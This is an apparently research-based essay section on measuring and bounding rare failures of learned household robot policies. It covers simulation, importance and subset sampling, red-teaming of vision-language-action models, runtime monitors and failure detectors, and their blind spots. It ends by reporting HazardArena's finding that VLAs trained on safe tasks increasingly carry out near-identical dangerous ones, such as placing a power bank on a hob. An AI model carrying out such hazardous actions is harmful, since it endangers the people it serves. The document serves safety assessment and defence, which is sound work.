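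In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how a policy's success rate changes with distance from its training data. They trained π0.5 on 147 short tasks, such as picking up a stapler, and then tested it from new starting positions. The policy succeeded at least 82.2% of the time when the gripper began within 40 millimetres of the paths in the training data, and 59.1% of the time when it began more than 60 millimetres away.

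These trials took place in a simulator. The task in the only test on a physical robot was to put a pear and an orange into a bowl, and Fang and colleagues give no success rate for it. The distance measure includes the gripper's position relative to the object, but not the gripper's angle, the lighting or other objects on the table. The comparison also doesn't separate distance from task difficulty. For each task, Fang and colleagues used one new starting position and shifted it by at most 40 millimetres. A start could therefore be more than 60 millimetres from the training paths only if the unshifted position was already at least 20 millimetres away, so the far trials may come disproportionately from tasks with poorer training coverage or awkward shapes.

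The decline is still plausible, and it helps explain why small errors grow. A slightly wrong movement takes the arm off the paths it learned, where its next movement is more likely to be wrong. Agia names these compounding errors as one reason learned policies fail in use. A gradual decline is also preferable to a sudden one, because a run-time monitor could use the distance as a warning sign.

How much performance a policy loses depends heavily on its training. Fang and colleagues tested two versions of π0.5 in the same simulator. The success rate of the version trained to do whole tasks in clean scenes fell from 85.8% to 40.0% when they randomised the scenes. The version trained on short tasks, when tested from the starting positions used in its training, fell only from 93.2% to 89.8%. The short tasks are easier, so the two drops are not strictly comparable. But no single adjustment converts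 a laboratory success rate into one for homes, so a company has to measure the loss for its own policy.

### Whether more data will make failures rare

There are strong grounds for optimism about reducing ordinary failures. Figure raised its success rate in unfamiliar homes from 9% to 56% by first training on a large dataset of human behaviour. Dyna Robotics (2026) reports a rise from 20% to between 80% and 90% on precision manufacturing tasks from the same kind of change. When Physical Intelligence removed the data collected in many other environments from π0.5's training, the share of trials in which the robot followed instructions about unfamiliar objects fell from 94% to 33%. According to The Robot Report, Physical Intelligence also says that training on corrections and on the robot's own experience doubled throughput on some tasks and made failures less frequent.

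Sunday's results bear most directly on unlisted situations. As Sunday increased the general training data, improvements from practice in its own rooms carried over better to unfamiliar rooms.

| Share of general training data | Success in familiar conditions | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

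If this holds for other tasks, one repair can prevent many kinds of failure, including some that nobody has seen. But each figure comes from 50 attempts. The difference between 90% and 92% is one attempt, and the 100% in the last row is compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%.

In a separate comparison, Sunday's failure rate fell from 24.4% with an eighth of the data to 0.9% with all of it, so each doubling of the data cut the rate to a third on average. Suppose one failure in a thousand caused a serious injury and successful tasks caused none. The fleet would then need a failure rate of 5 in 100,000, which would take about 26 times as much data if the trend continued. But the trend rests on four points and would have to continue far below any failure rate Sunday has measured. The injury share is also hypothetical, and the real share could rise as the easy, harmless failures disappear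 and owners stop watching the robot.

None of these trials was large enough to measure failure rates near one in 100,000. Sunday attributes the remaining gap to difficult edge cases and to failures that appear only after repeated runs. It breaks its seven failures down by garment (three T-shirts, two pairs of leggings, a pair of pants and a blouse) but not by cause. If all seven had the same cause, the robot would resemble Koopman's car A and a single repair might remove most of the problem, whereas seven different causes would suggest it is more like car B.

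## Simulation and the search for rare failures

A simulated robot can attempt millions of tasks without endangering anyone, so simulation might reveal rare failures that physical trials cannot. For each run, the simulator draws conditions at random, such as the weight of a mug and the position of the person reaching for it, and calculates what the policy and its surroundings do next. The share of runs that end in harm is an estimate of the probability of harm, provided the simulator and the mix of conditions match reality.

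### The cost of plain simulation

If an event has probability p, it will occur about Np times in N runs, and chance makes this count vary by about √(Np). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(Np). Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, conclude that keeping the error down to a fraction δ takes

N ≈ 1/(pδ²) runs.

Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event to within 10% by plain simulation takes 100 million runs, about 100 of which end in the event. The number of runs needed does not depend on how many variables the simulator has. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, notes that engineers therefore often use plain simulation to check faster methods.

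A large company could run 100 million simple simulations. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) simulated 30,000 attempts to pick up an object and put it down in under 14 hours on one graphics card. At that speed, 100 million attempts would take about five years on one card, or two days on a thousand. Simulating a kitchen with people, pets and hot liquids would take far more computation than simulating an object on a table, and the company would have to repeat the work after every update.

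### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than in reality, then correcting for the change. If p(u) is the real probability of conditions u and q(u) is their probability in the simulator, each failure counts with weight p(u)/q(u):

failure probability ≈ (1/N) × the sum of p(u)/q(u) over all runs that failed.

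Suppose steam clouds the tea robot's camera in one delivery in 10,000, and one in a hundred of those deliveries ends in a scald. The probability of a scald from steam is then one in a million. The company simulates 20,000 deliveries, adding steam to half of them and drawing the other half from ordinary conditions. About 100 of the 10,000 steamy runs end in a scald. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

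100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 1 in a million.

This is as accurate as plain simulation with 5,000 times as many runs, but only because the company knew that steam was dangerous. Suppose something else causes another scald per million deliveries when the air is clear. The 10,000 ordinary runs have a 1% chance of including one. If none occurs, the estimate stays at one in a million, which is half the true risk. If one occurs, it has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 101 in a million. The method is right on average, but a company that uses it once will get an answer that is either too low or far too high. Beck and Zuev add that choosing a good q is difficult when there are many uncertain variables.

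Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper limit that allows for failures outside the suspected danger zone. They draw a share α of the runs from that zone and the rest from ordinary conditions, so that no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β,

failure probability ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

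where Z is the weighted estimate and V is the variance of the weighted results.

They tested the method on two simulated systems. In the first, a car had to brake behind another from speeds and distances that a simplified model had classed as safe. That model assumed hard braking, but the test assumed much gentler braking, so about 0.85% of the starts ended in a collision. The gap between the new limit and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, while the gap for the limit from plain simulation shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N. In the second, a drone had to stay within a band of heights and failed in about 1.37% of runs. After a million runs, the new limit was 1.38% and the limit from plain simulation was 1.43%.

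Neither system used a learned policy, and both failed often enough to give thousands of failures in a million runs. For rarer events the limit is much less useful. In the tea example, it would be about 860 scalds per million deliveries at 95% confidence, although the estimate is one per million. By the 3/T rule, 20,000 ordinary runs without a scald would have given a limit of 150 per million. A tighter formula would not solve the problem, because 10,000 ordinary runs without a scald cannot rule out a rate of 300 per million in clear air. Importance sampling can measure a danger that the company already suspects with relatively few runs, but ruling out unsuspected dangers still takes millions of ordinary runs.

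One of the four researchers works at DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment and could use such limits. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* acknowledges that any such limit depends on how well the simulator represents the real system and whether the assumed operating conditions are right.

### Accelerated tests of driverless cars

Researchers had already used this approach to shorten the testing of driverless cars. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues estimated that plain testing in lifelike simulated traffic would take hundreds of millions of miles. They trained the surrounding vehicles to make hostile manoeuvres at a few well-chosen moments, while keeping the estimated accident rate unbiased.

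Feng, Sun and colleagues took this further in a 2023 *Nature* paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the neural networks that control the surrounding vehicles only on safety-critical data, so that a test car would meet rare events more often (Michigan Engineering, 2023). They then drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while feeding it simulated traffic. They reported that their method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

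If the same speed-up applied to the 275 million miles that RAND calculated for driverless cars, a developer would need to drive between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. But the estimate is unbiased only with respect to the researchers' model of traffic. A hazard missing from that model, such as a ladder falling off a lorry, will never appear in the test, however many miles the car drives.

### Subset simulation

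Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Zuev illustrates the principle with coin tosses. The probability of 20 heads in a row is about one in a million, but each further head has a probability of one half, which is easy to estimate. Multiplying the 20 estimates gives the probability of the whole run.

For the household robot, suppose serious injuries begin when the arm presses on someone with 150 newtons. The company simulates 1,000 handovers and finds that the hardest tenth exceed 20 newtons. Starting from those 100 runs, an algorithm makes small random changes to the conditions, favours likely conditions over unlikely ones, and rejects any change that brings the force below 20 newtons. This produces 1,000 runs above 20 newtons, of which the hardest tenth might exceed 45. The algorithm then repeats the process from that tenth. If it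 takes six such steps to reach 150 newtons, the probability that a handover reaches that force is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

Beck and Zuev calculate that for an event this rare, subset simulation is about 800 times as efficient as plain simulation, so 125,000 runs would replace 100 million. Engineers developed it to study tall buildings and bridges in earthquakes, where a slightly stronger shock usually causes slightly more movement. The household company would need a similar measurement, one that rises gradually as the robot gets closer to injuring someone. Like extreme value theory, subset simulation would probably miss injuries that happen only when a sensor fails.

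### Searching for failures

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Importance sampling and subset simulation estimate the probability. Many of the tools developers use to test robots only do the first or second task.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018, *Adaptive Stress Testing*). It uses reinforcement learning to choose disturbances such as sensor noise or the movements of other aircraft. The reward is higher when the disturbances cause a failure and when they are probable. Probability matters because a failure is nearly always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into any driver's lane at the last moment, but a developer learns little from simulating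 this.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, while the FAA was still developing it. They searched for the most likely ways two or three aircraft could nearly collide, and reported them to the developers. They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor did not. The robot company could run this second kind of search before every monthly update to look for tasks that the old policy does safely and the new one does not. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to driverless cars and found more probable failures by using deep reinforcement learning.

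A search for failures in simulation can miss some, so finding none does not prove that there are none. A long list of failures also does not prove that a robot is dangerous, because those failures may never happen in practice. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), methods that look for individual failures also tend to converge on a single one. That could be enough for a robot like Koopman's car A, but for one like car B, the most likely failure is only a tiny part of the risk. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) recommends estimating the probability of failure, since this also finds individual failures and shows which is most likely.

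### Red teaming and ROBOGATE

Red teaming means looking for conditions that make a system fail. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) makes small changes to the shapes of objects until a policy can no longer grasp them, insert them or operate their moving parts. A vision-language model chooses where to deform each object, and it caused severe grasping failures in fewer attempts than people did.

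*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) addresses the problem of searches that keep finding the same failure. Its method, Q-DEG, rewards the search both for making the policy fail and for varying the environments. The researchers tested three VLAs in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, then retrained each model on its own successful runs from the search. They report that this improved robustness more than the comparison methods did, and that the benefits carried over better to physical robots.

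Red teaming helps developers fix a policy, but neither method estimates how often the failures it finds would occur in homes. If a policy drops any mug whose handle is 5% thicker than usual, fixing this could prevent many scalds or none, depending on how many people own such mugs.

ROBOGATE maps the conditions under which failures begin. In ROBOGATE, Kim varied eight parameters: the object's friction, mass, balance, size, shape and position, the number of obstacles, and errors in the robot's joints. Kim first spread 20,000 runs evenly across the possible values, half on each of two robot arms, although only five parameters applied to the second arm. A second stage added 10,000 runs on the first arm, using parameter values at which it had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time.

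The extra runs slightly improved a statistical model that predicts failures. The probability that it rates a random failed attempt as riskier than a random successful one rose from 75% to 78%. Kim also derives a formula for the friction at which half of all attempts succeed. The formula gives 0.43 for a 100-gram object and 0.82 for a one-kilogram object, although the paper's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object.

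The map shows which objects to avoid, but it does little to bound the risk. Kim made it with a scripted controller, and a learned policy may fail on different ones. Uniform sampling also ignores how common each kind of object is, so the first arm's 33% success rate does not predict its success rate in any factory. A household robot that fails half the time would never go on sale, so its company needs to know where the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and ROBOGATE's second stage avoids that region.

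### Correcting simulations with real trials

A simulator can be wrong and still be useful if the company measures its error. Prediction-powered inference does this by running some trials both in simulation and on a real robot:

real success rate ≈ average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials.

Suppose a robot delivers a mug successfully in 90% of 2,000 simulated trials. The company then runs each of 50 further trials both in simulation and in the real world, and the robot succeeds in 88% of the simulated ones and 80% of the real ones. Subtracting this 8-point difference from the original 90% gives an estimated real success rate of 82%.

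In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested this on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They combined 60 paired evaluations at a time with hundreds or thousands of simulated ones. They evaluated two policies, one trained on a single task and the other a version of π₀, a general-purpose VLA, that they had fine-tuned.

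| Policy | Correlation between simulated and real scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task policy | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | none |

For the single-task policy, 700 extra simulations narrowed the confidence interval from about 19 percentage points to 16. Further simulations soon stop helping, because the 60 pairs limit the precision of the correction. In the last row, removing one difficult starting position made the simulator useless for predicting which real trials would go well.

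Saving a quarter of the trials is worthwhile when each one takes a person several minutes, and choosing trials well could save more. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the results so far to choose the next camera position, table height and object position to try, within a budget of 100 real trials.

For serious injuries, the method barely reduces the amount of real-world testing needed. If nobody is hurt in 60 paired trials, either in reality or in simulation, the measured correction is zero. But up to 5% of real trials could still involve an injury that the simulator misses. The company would still need the 3 million injury-free hours that the 3/T rule requires.

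### What a simulator leaves out

The most serious objection to simulation concerns λᵤ, the risk from unlisted hazards. A simulator samples only the variables built into it. None of ROBOGATE's eight parameters, for example, describes a person. If a simulator leaves out steam, a scald caused by steam has probability zero in every run, and no weighting of the runs can correct that.

The objection is weaker for unexpected combinations of things the simulator does include. A simulator with a dog, a lead and a wheeled robot may show the lead getting caught in the wheels, even if no analyst thought of it. Simulation can therefore uncover some of λᵤ, but how much depends on what the simulator includes and how accurately it models those things.

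Simulators can give very different results for the same model, so their accuracy is hard to take for granted. Kim fine-tuned a VLA, GR00T N1.6, which succeeded in 97.65% of trials on LIBERO, which runs in one simulator, but in none of 68 scenarios in another. Kim attributes the gap to differences in images, physics and objects. A scripted controller passed all 68 scenarios, so the tasks were possible, but this does not rule out a mistake in how Kim connected the model to the second simulator. All seven VLAs that Kim tested there scored zero, even in the easiest scenarios. The model may also have memorised LIBERO, since Kim cites earlier work in which models that scored above 90% on it fell to nearly zero after small changes within the same simulator. Whichever explanation is right, the LIBERO score did not predict performance in the second simulator. Kim did not test the model on a real robot.

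One response is to learn the simulator from data instead of writing it by hand. A world model is a neural network that predicts the next video frames from a robot's actions. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), the policy acts on these predicted frames as if they came from its camera. If steam appeared often enough in the training videos, such a model could reproduce it without anyone listing it as a hazard, but rare hazards are also rare in videos. Badithela and colleagues report that simulated rankings of policies, including some from world models, often agree with real ones. Ranking policies by ordinary success is much easier, however, than predicting a rare injury. Badithela and colleagues also warn that world models still generate things that aren't there and have trouble reproducing real-world physics, and they leave comparing individual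 predictions with real trials to future work.

Another reply is to take scenarios from recordings. CCAT (2023), a transport research centre, describes sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit that record the movements of cars and pedestrians for use in simulations. Recordings make common situations realistic and include some that nobody would have invented. They cannot include situations that have not yet happened at those intersections, and the missing mass estimate suggests how common these are. Recordings also show only how people reacted to what happened at the time, so if the simulated robot does something different, someone has to model how the woman in the armchair would respond.

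Developers could also check the simulator against real incidents. NASA's poorly validated model of foam damage and Boeing's incomplete simulator sessions show why this matters. Neither ROBOGATE nor Dietrich and colleagues compared simulated failures with real incidents. For a fair check, the company would have to freeze the simulator and then see, for each new injury, whether the simulator had already produced one of that kind. If it had done so for all of the next 30 serious injuries, the share of such injuries that it cannot produce would be at most 9.5%, with 95% confidence, as long as homes and the policy stayed the same. That would be direct evidence about λᵤ, but at the fleet's target rate, 30 serious injuries would take a year and a half to occur.

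## Proofs and independent safeguards around a learned policy

Neither trials nor simulations can show that a learned policy will never give a dangerous command. The alternative, following aviation's rule for single failures, is to assume that the policy will fail and add an independent safeguard, which does not rely on the policy and can override it. The company then needs proofs or test results only for the safeguard, which can be much simpler than the policy.

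### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the simplex architecture in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the system, a simple one that engineers can verify serves as a backup, and a monitor switches control between them. Aviation engineers call the general approach run-time assurance. American F-16 fighters have used one such system since 2014. A computer calculates whether the aircraft can still pull up before it hits the ground, and takes over at the last moment if the pilot does nothing, regardless of whether the pilot has fainted or misread an instrument.

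To apply this to a robot, engineers first work out the recoverable region, the set of all states from which the simple controller can keep the robot safe. Before each action, the monitor checks that the robot would still be in that region one control period later, even if the policy gave the worst command it could. If not, the simple controller takes over. A robot that starts in the region therefore never leaves it, whatever the policy commands.

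Suppose the tea robot's hand must stay at least 20 centimetres from the woman's face. If the hand moves at 0.6 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 0.6²/(2 × 2) = 0.09 metres to stop. With a hundredth of a second between checks, it travels another 6 millimetres before the brakes act. The monitor must therefore trigger the brakes when the hand is about 30 centimetres from her face.

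This guarantee still holds after retraining because it does not depend on how the policy behaves. It does depend on the brakes working, the engineers' model of the arm being right, and the robot locating the woman's face correctly. The F-16 uses a stored map of terrain that stays still, but the robot has to locate a person who can move, using its sensors and usually another neural network. Finding people is a narrower problem than behaving safely in every situation, but errors in it can invalidate the guarantee.

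### Barrier functions

A simplex monitor switches abruptly from one controller to the other, whereas a control barrier function corrects the policy's commands gradually. Engineers choose a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the edge of danger. They then require

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

so that h may fall, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero. If h starts positive, it stays above h(0)e^(−αt) and never reaches zero. At each moment, a filter finds the command closest to the policy's own that meets this condition.

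For the woman's face, h could be the distance d minus 0.2 metres. With α at 2 per second, the hand may approach her at no more than 2(d − 0.2) metres per second. The limit is 0.6 metres per second at a distance of 0.5 metres, 0.2 metres per second at 0.3 metres, and zero at 0.2 metres. If she leans forward at 0.3 metres per second when the hand is 0.3 metres away, the filter makes the hand retreat at 0.1 metres per second, which works only if there is room behind it.

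This version assumes that the hand reaches its commanded speed at once. For a real arm, engineers need equations that describe how each command changes the robot's state. Ahmed and Begum (2026) point out in *TAIL-Safe* that such methods need known dynamics and are hard to scale up to policies that work from camera images. Engineers have good equations for an arm, but not for an open mug of tea on a moving tray or a dog's lead on the floor.

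### Limits on distance, speed and force

Factories already protect people from robot arms without proving anything about the software that plans the movements. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has included detailed rules for people working beside robots since its 2025 revision. Under one of its methods, speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop before a person can reach it. The minimum separation is roughly

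person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + allowance for sensor error.

For a person walking at 1.6 metres per second and an arm moving at 0.5, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds and a sensor allowance of 10 centimetres, the required separation is about 87 centimetres. A robot cannot hand anyone a mug from that far away, so this method can protect the visitor walking past but not the woman in the armchair to whom it is handing the mug.

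Force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle. If a moving arm hits a part of the body that gives like a spring, the arm's energy goes into compressing it, and the peak force is

F = v√(μk),

where v is the speed of impact, k the stiffness of the body part, and μ a mass that combines those of the arm and the body part. With μ at 3.6 kilograms and k at 25 newtons per millimetre, an impact at 0.5 metres per second produces 150 newtons, and halving the speed halves the force. A limit on speed or energy therefore limits the force too, whatever made the arm move.

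These limits reduce both the risk from listed hazards and λᵤ, the injury rate from unlisted ones. But a force that is harmless from a padded hand can injure someone if the hand is holding a fork.

### What a safeguard contributes

Suppose the household robot's policy is quite poor and gives a dangerous command every 100 hours. A person is within reach one time in ten, and the safeguard fails one time in a thousand. If every dangerous command that gets past the safeguard with someone in reach causes a serious injury, the injury rate is

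1/100 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1 per million hours.

That is exactly the fleet's target, even though the policy gives 200,000 dangerous commands a year. The safeguard is also much easier to test than the whole robot. By the 3/T rule, about 3,000 staged dangerous commands without a failure would support the failure rate of one in a thousand, and the tests could use a dummy instead of a person.

The calculation assumes that the safeguard can recognise every kind of dangerous command. If it cannot recognise some of them, those commands get through every time:

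| Share of dangerous commands it cannot recognise | Serious injuries per million hours | Serious injuries per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 40 |
| 1% | 11 | 220 |
| 5% | 51 | about 1,020 |
| 20% | 201 | about 4,000 |

At 5%, the rate is about fifty times the target. Better engineering of the safeguard would hardly help, because 50 injuries per million hours would remain even if it never failed on the commands it recognises. The company should therefore focus on finding out what the safeguard cannot recognise.

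Staged tests cannot measure that share, because engineers stage only the dangers they have thought of. The company would need a representative sample of the dangerous commands that its policy gives in operation. If each robot's policy gave one every 100 hours, 100 test robots would take 18 months to produce 3,000 such commands. If the safeguard recognised all of them, the unrecognised share would be at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The test would take a tenth of the 3 million hours needed to bound the injury rate directly, and the robots could work with nobody in reach. But someone would have to review the recordings for dangerous commands that the safeguard missed, and reviewers could easily overlook the same dangers as its designers.

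The one-in-ten figure is also uncertain. People make a scene more complicated, so a policy may go wrong mostly when somebody is near. If someone were within reach at every dangerous command, the injury rate would be ten times as high.

### A channel that may be perfect

A company might add a second safeguard, but it usually cannot just multiply the two failure probabilities, because the safeguards may fail together. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplication is valid for two safeguards, which they call channels. Channel A is complex, and its developer claims only that it rarely fails. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in the conditions of use. Nobody can be sure of this, so the assessor gives a probability that B is imperfect. Then, for each demand on the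 safeguards,

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

B can fail only if it is imperfect, and the formula rests on the cautious assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Whether A fails is independent of whether B is imperfect, because the first depends on which demand arrives and the second was settled when B's design was finished. For the robot, A could be a camera-based monitor that fails on one demand in 1,000, and B a simple limiter on speed and force. If there is a 10% chance that the limiter is imperfect, both fail on at most one demand in 10,000.

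That figure is an average over two possibilities. All 10,000 robots share a limiter design, so there is a 90% chance that the safeguards never fail together anywhere in the fleet, and a 10% chance that they fail together in up to one demand in a thousand.

The independence also holds only for the two true probabilities. An assessor has to estimate them, and the uncertainties about A and B may be correlated. Suppose there is a 10% chance that both design teams worked from a faulty list of requirements. If they did, A fails one time in ten and B is certainly imperfect. Otherwise, A fails one time in a thousand and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the average figures for A and B gives a joint failure probability of about 0.0012, but the correct value is 0.01, more than eight times as high.

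Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, argue that assessors can avoid this problem for one type of failure, in which a program finishes its calculation too late. They propose measuring how long channel A takes and analysing channel B's code mathematically, so that a mistake in one kind of evidence gives little reason to expect a mistake in the other. They assume that the deadlines are right, since an overly generous deadline would undermine both channels.

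The result also requires that the two channels protect against the same dangers. Littlewood and Rushby start with the case where either channel can bring the system to a safe state. A force limiter cannot bring the system to a safe state when the robot sets a bowl of grapes in front of a toddler. For that hazard, B is certainly imperfect, so the bound is no better than A's failure probability. Even a formal proof leaves some doubt about perfection, because the proof software or the specification could be wrong (Zhao, 2016, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*).

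### Proofs about the network itself

A program called a verifier can also prove properties of a neural network directly. Given a set of possible inputs and a property, it either proves that the network's output has the property for every input in the set or finds a counterexample. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues applied a verifier called Reluplex to an experimental drone version of the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X. This version used 45 networks with 300 hidden units each. One property was that the system must not advise a turn in a certain situation with another aircraft far away. Reluplex proved several properties and found a counterexample to another.

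Verification is hard because each hidden unit is either on or off, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and the verifier has to rule out huge numbers of them at once. Later verifiers have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they have mostly proved only that the answer for one particular picture stays the same if every pixel changes by a tiny amount. VLAs have billions of parameters. They also act repeatedly, so a proof would have to cover how each action affects the next image.

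More computing power would not remove the other obstacle, the lack of a specification. The drone networks had five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers could describe "far away and slower" in numbers. Nobody can do the same for camera images of a toddler near a bowl of grapes. For a household robot, verification is therefore more promising for a small safeguard network that takes a few force and distance readings than for the policy.

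### Learned failure detectors

If engineers cannot write down what failure looks like, they can try to learn it from data. Many detectors built this way use conformal prediction to set their alarm threshold. Suppose a detector scores how unusual a robot's behavior is throughout each run, and engineers record the highest score from each of 19 successful runs. If a twentieth successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a one in 20 chance of ranking first. An alarm that goes off only above the highest of the 19 recorded scores will therefore interrupt at most 5% of successful runs on average. This limit on false alarms holds for any scoring method, even one that is bad at detecting failures.

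The guarantee in this example limits false alarms, but a safeguard mainly needs a limit on missed failures. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) obtain one by applying the same ranking argument to unsafe runs. People watch recordings, which may be simulated, and mark when the robot becomes unsafe. The detector warns whenever the robot comes close enough to one of the marked states. To guarantee that it misses no more than one unsafe run in a thousand without constant alarms, the company would need at least 999 marked examples.

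*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a detector that needs no examples of failure. It looks for unfamiliar camera images and for uncertainty in the policy's next movement. To detect unfamiliar images, it uses a small network that has learned to copy another network's outputs on images from successful runs and copies them badly on anything else. To measure uncertainty, it samples many possible next movements from the policy and estimates their entropy, which is low if they cluster around a few options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and high if they are scattered. In the standard version, FIPER raises an alarm only if both signs persist.

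They tested it on three simulated and two physical tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair.

| Alarm condition | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Conformal, varying over the run | 72% | 84% |
| Both signs | Conformal, constant | 59% | 87% |
| Both signs | Simpler, varying over the run | 91% | 65% |
| Either sign | Simpler, varying over the run | 100% | 5% |

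Römer and colleagues prefer the third setting because it best balances accuracy and early warning, but their guarantee does not cover it. At 20 tasks an hour, a household robot with that setting would stop needlessly about seven times an hour and miss 9% of failures. If the detector missed dangerous commands at the same rate, it would leave 90 serious injuries per million hours in the worked example. It could still be useful for deciding when to slow down or ask for help.

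Ahmed and Begum's TAIL-Safe also corrects the robot's movements. It scores whether the object is in view, looks familiar and is in a good position to grasp, and a neural network predicts the lowest score in the rest of the run. If the predicted score is negative, TAIL-Safe adjusts the next movement in the direction that raises it. The network learned from about 500 runs per task in a simulated copy of the workspace, and about 40% of those runs failed.

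On a physical arm, with the objects or the starting position disturbed, the policy alone succeeded in 20% to 25% of trials on two tabletop tasks. The 25% cannot be exact, since it would mean 12.5 successes in 50 trials. With TAIL-Safe, the policy succeeded in all 50 trials of each task, though this is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. The monitor classed 0.84% of unsafe states as safe, eight times the miss rate the worked example allows. Ahmed and Begum call their assurance empirical and say it applies only while objects stay within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their usual positions. None of the three scores takes account of people.

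A third approach is to use a general vision-language model to predict unsafe situations. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on recordings in which mobile robots came too close to people or obstacles 86 times. The best settings produced some warning before 84 of these events, but a model that always warned would have done so before all 86. A warning is useful only if it leaves time to react and brake, and does not come so early that the robot would stop for no apparent reason. Even with a five-second window, the best setting gave a well-timed warning for only 19 events, and most warnings came too early. When the robot was already in an unsafe situation, no setting recognised this in more than 1.06% of the images. The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and had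 not been trained for the task, so larger ones may do better.

### Why the guarantees lapse in new conditions

The ranking argument works only if the next run is interchangeable with the earlier ones. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the company sets the alarm using runs in bright laboratories and a customer uses the robot in a dim room, every run may look stranger than all those on record, and the 5% limit no longer applies. Römer and colleagues allowed false-alarm rates of between 1% and 10%, yet with the first setting in the table, 16% of successful runs set off an alarm, probably partly because the tests included deliberately altered conditions. They had also trained and calibrated the detector on the same runs, which they acknowledge the proof does not strictly allow.

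Missed failures are a more harmful result of a shift than false alarms. A detector that looks for similarity to past failures, as Feldman and colleagues' does, may miss a new kind of failure that resembles none of them. FIPER misses failures when the policy produces wrong actions with little uncertainty. Ahmed and Begum found evidence that this happens. They trained five copies of a policy from different random starting points and used disagreement among them as a warning. Disagreement predicted failure hardly better than chance, because the copies tended to produce the same wrong action.

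Both FIPER and TAIL-Safe also use the part of the policy's network that processes camera images. If that part cannot distinguish a glass door from an open one, the detector may not flag anything unusual. So neither system is an independent safeguard, and the company would have to recalibrate both after retraining the policy. A force limiter needs no recalibration, because it measures force directly and its limit is based on what a human body can withstand.

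### Hazards of meaning

Suppose the woman asks for her evening tablets and the robot brings her late husband's. It moves slowly, keeps away from her face and places the box gently in her hand. No limit on speed, force or distance would prevent this mistake, nor would it prevent the robot from putting a pan on the stove, turning on the heat and leaving to fold towels. The harm depends on what the objects are and who uses them, and it may come long after the robot stops moving.

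Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, tested whether VLAs avoid such hazards. They paired each safe task with a dangerous one that requires almost the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray and putting it on a hob. They trained the models only on the safe tasks, but as the models improved at these, they also carried out more of the dangerous ones.

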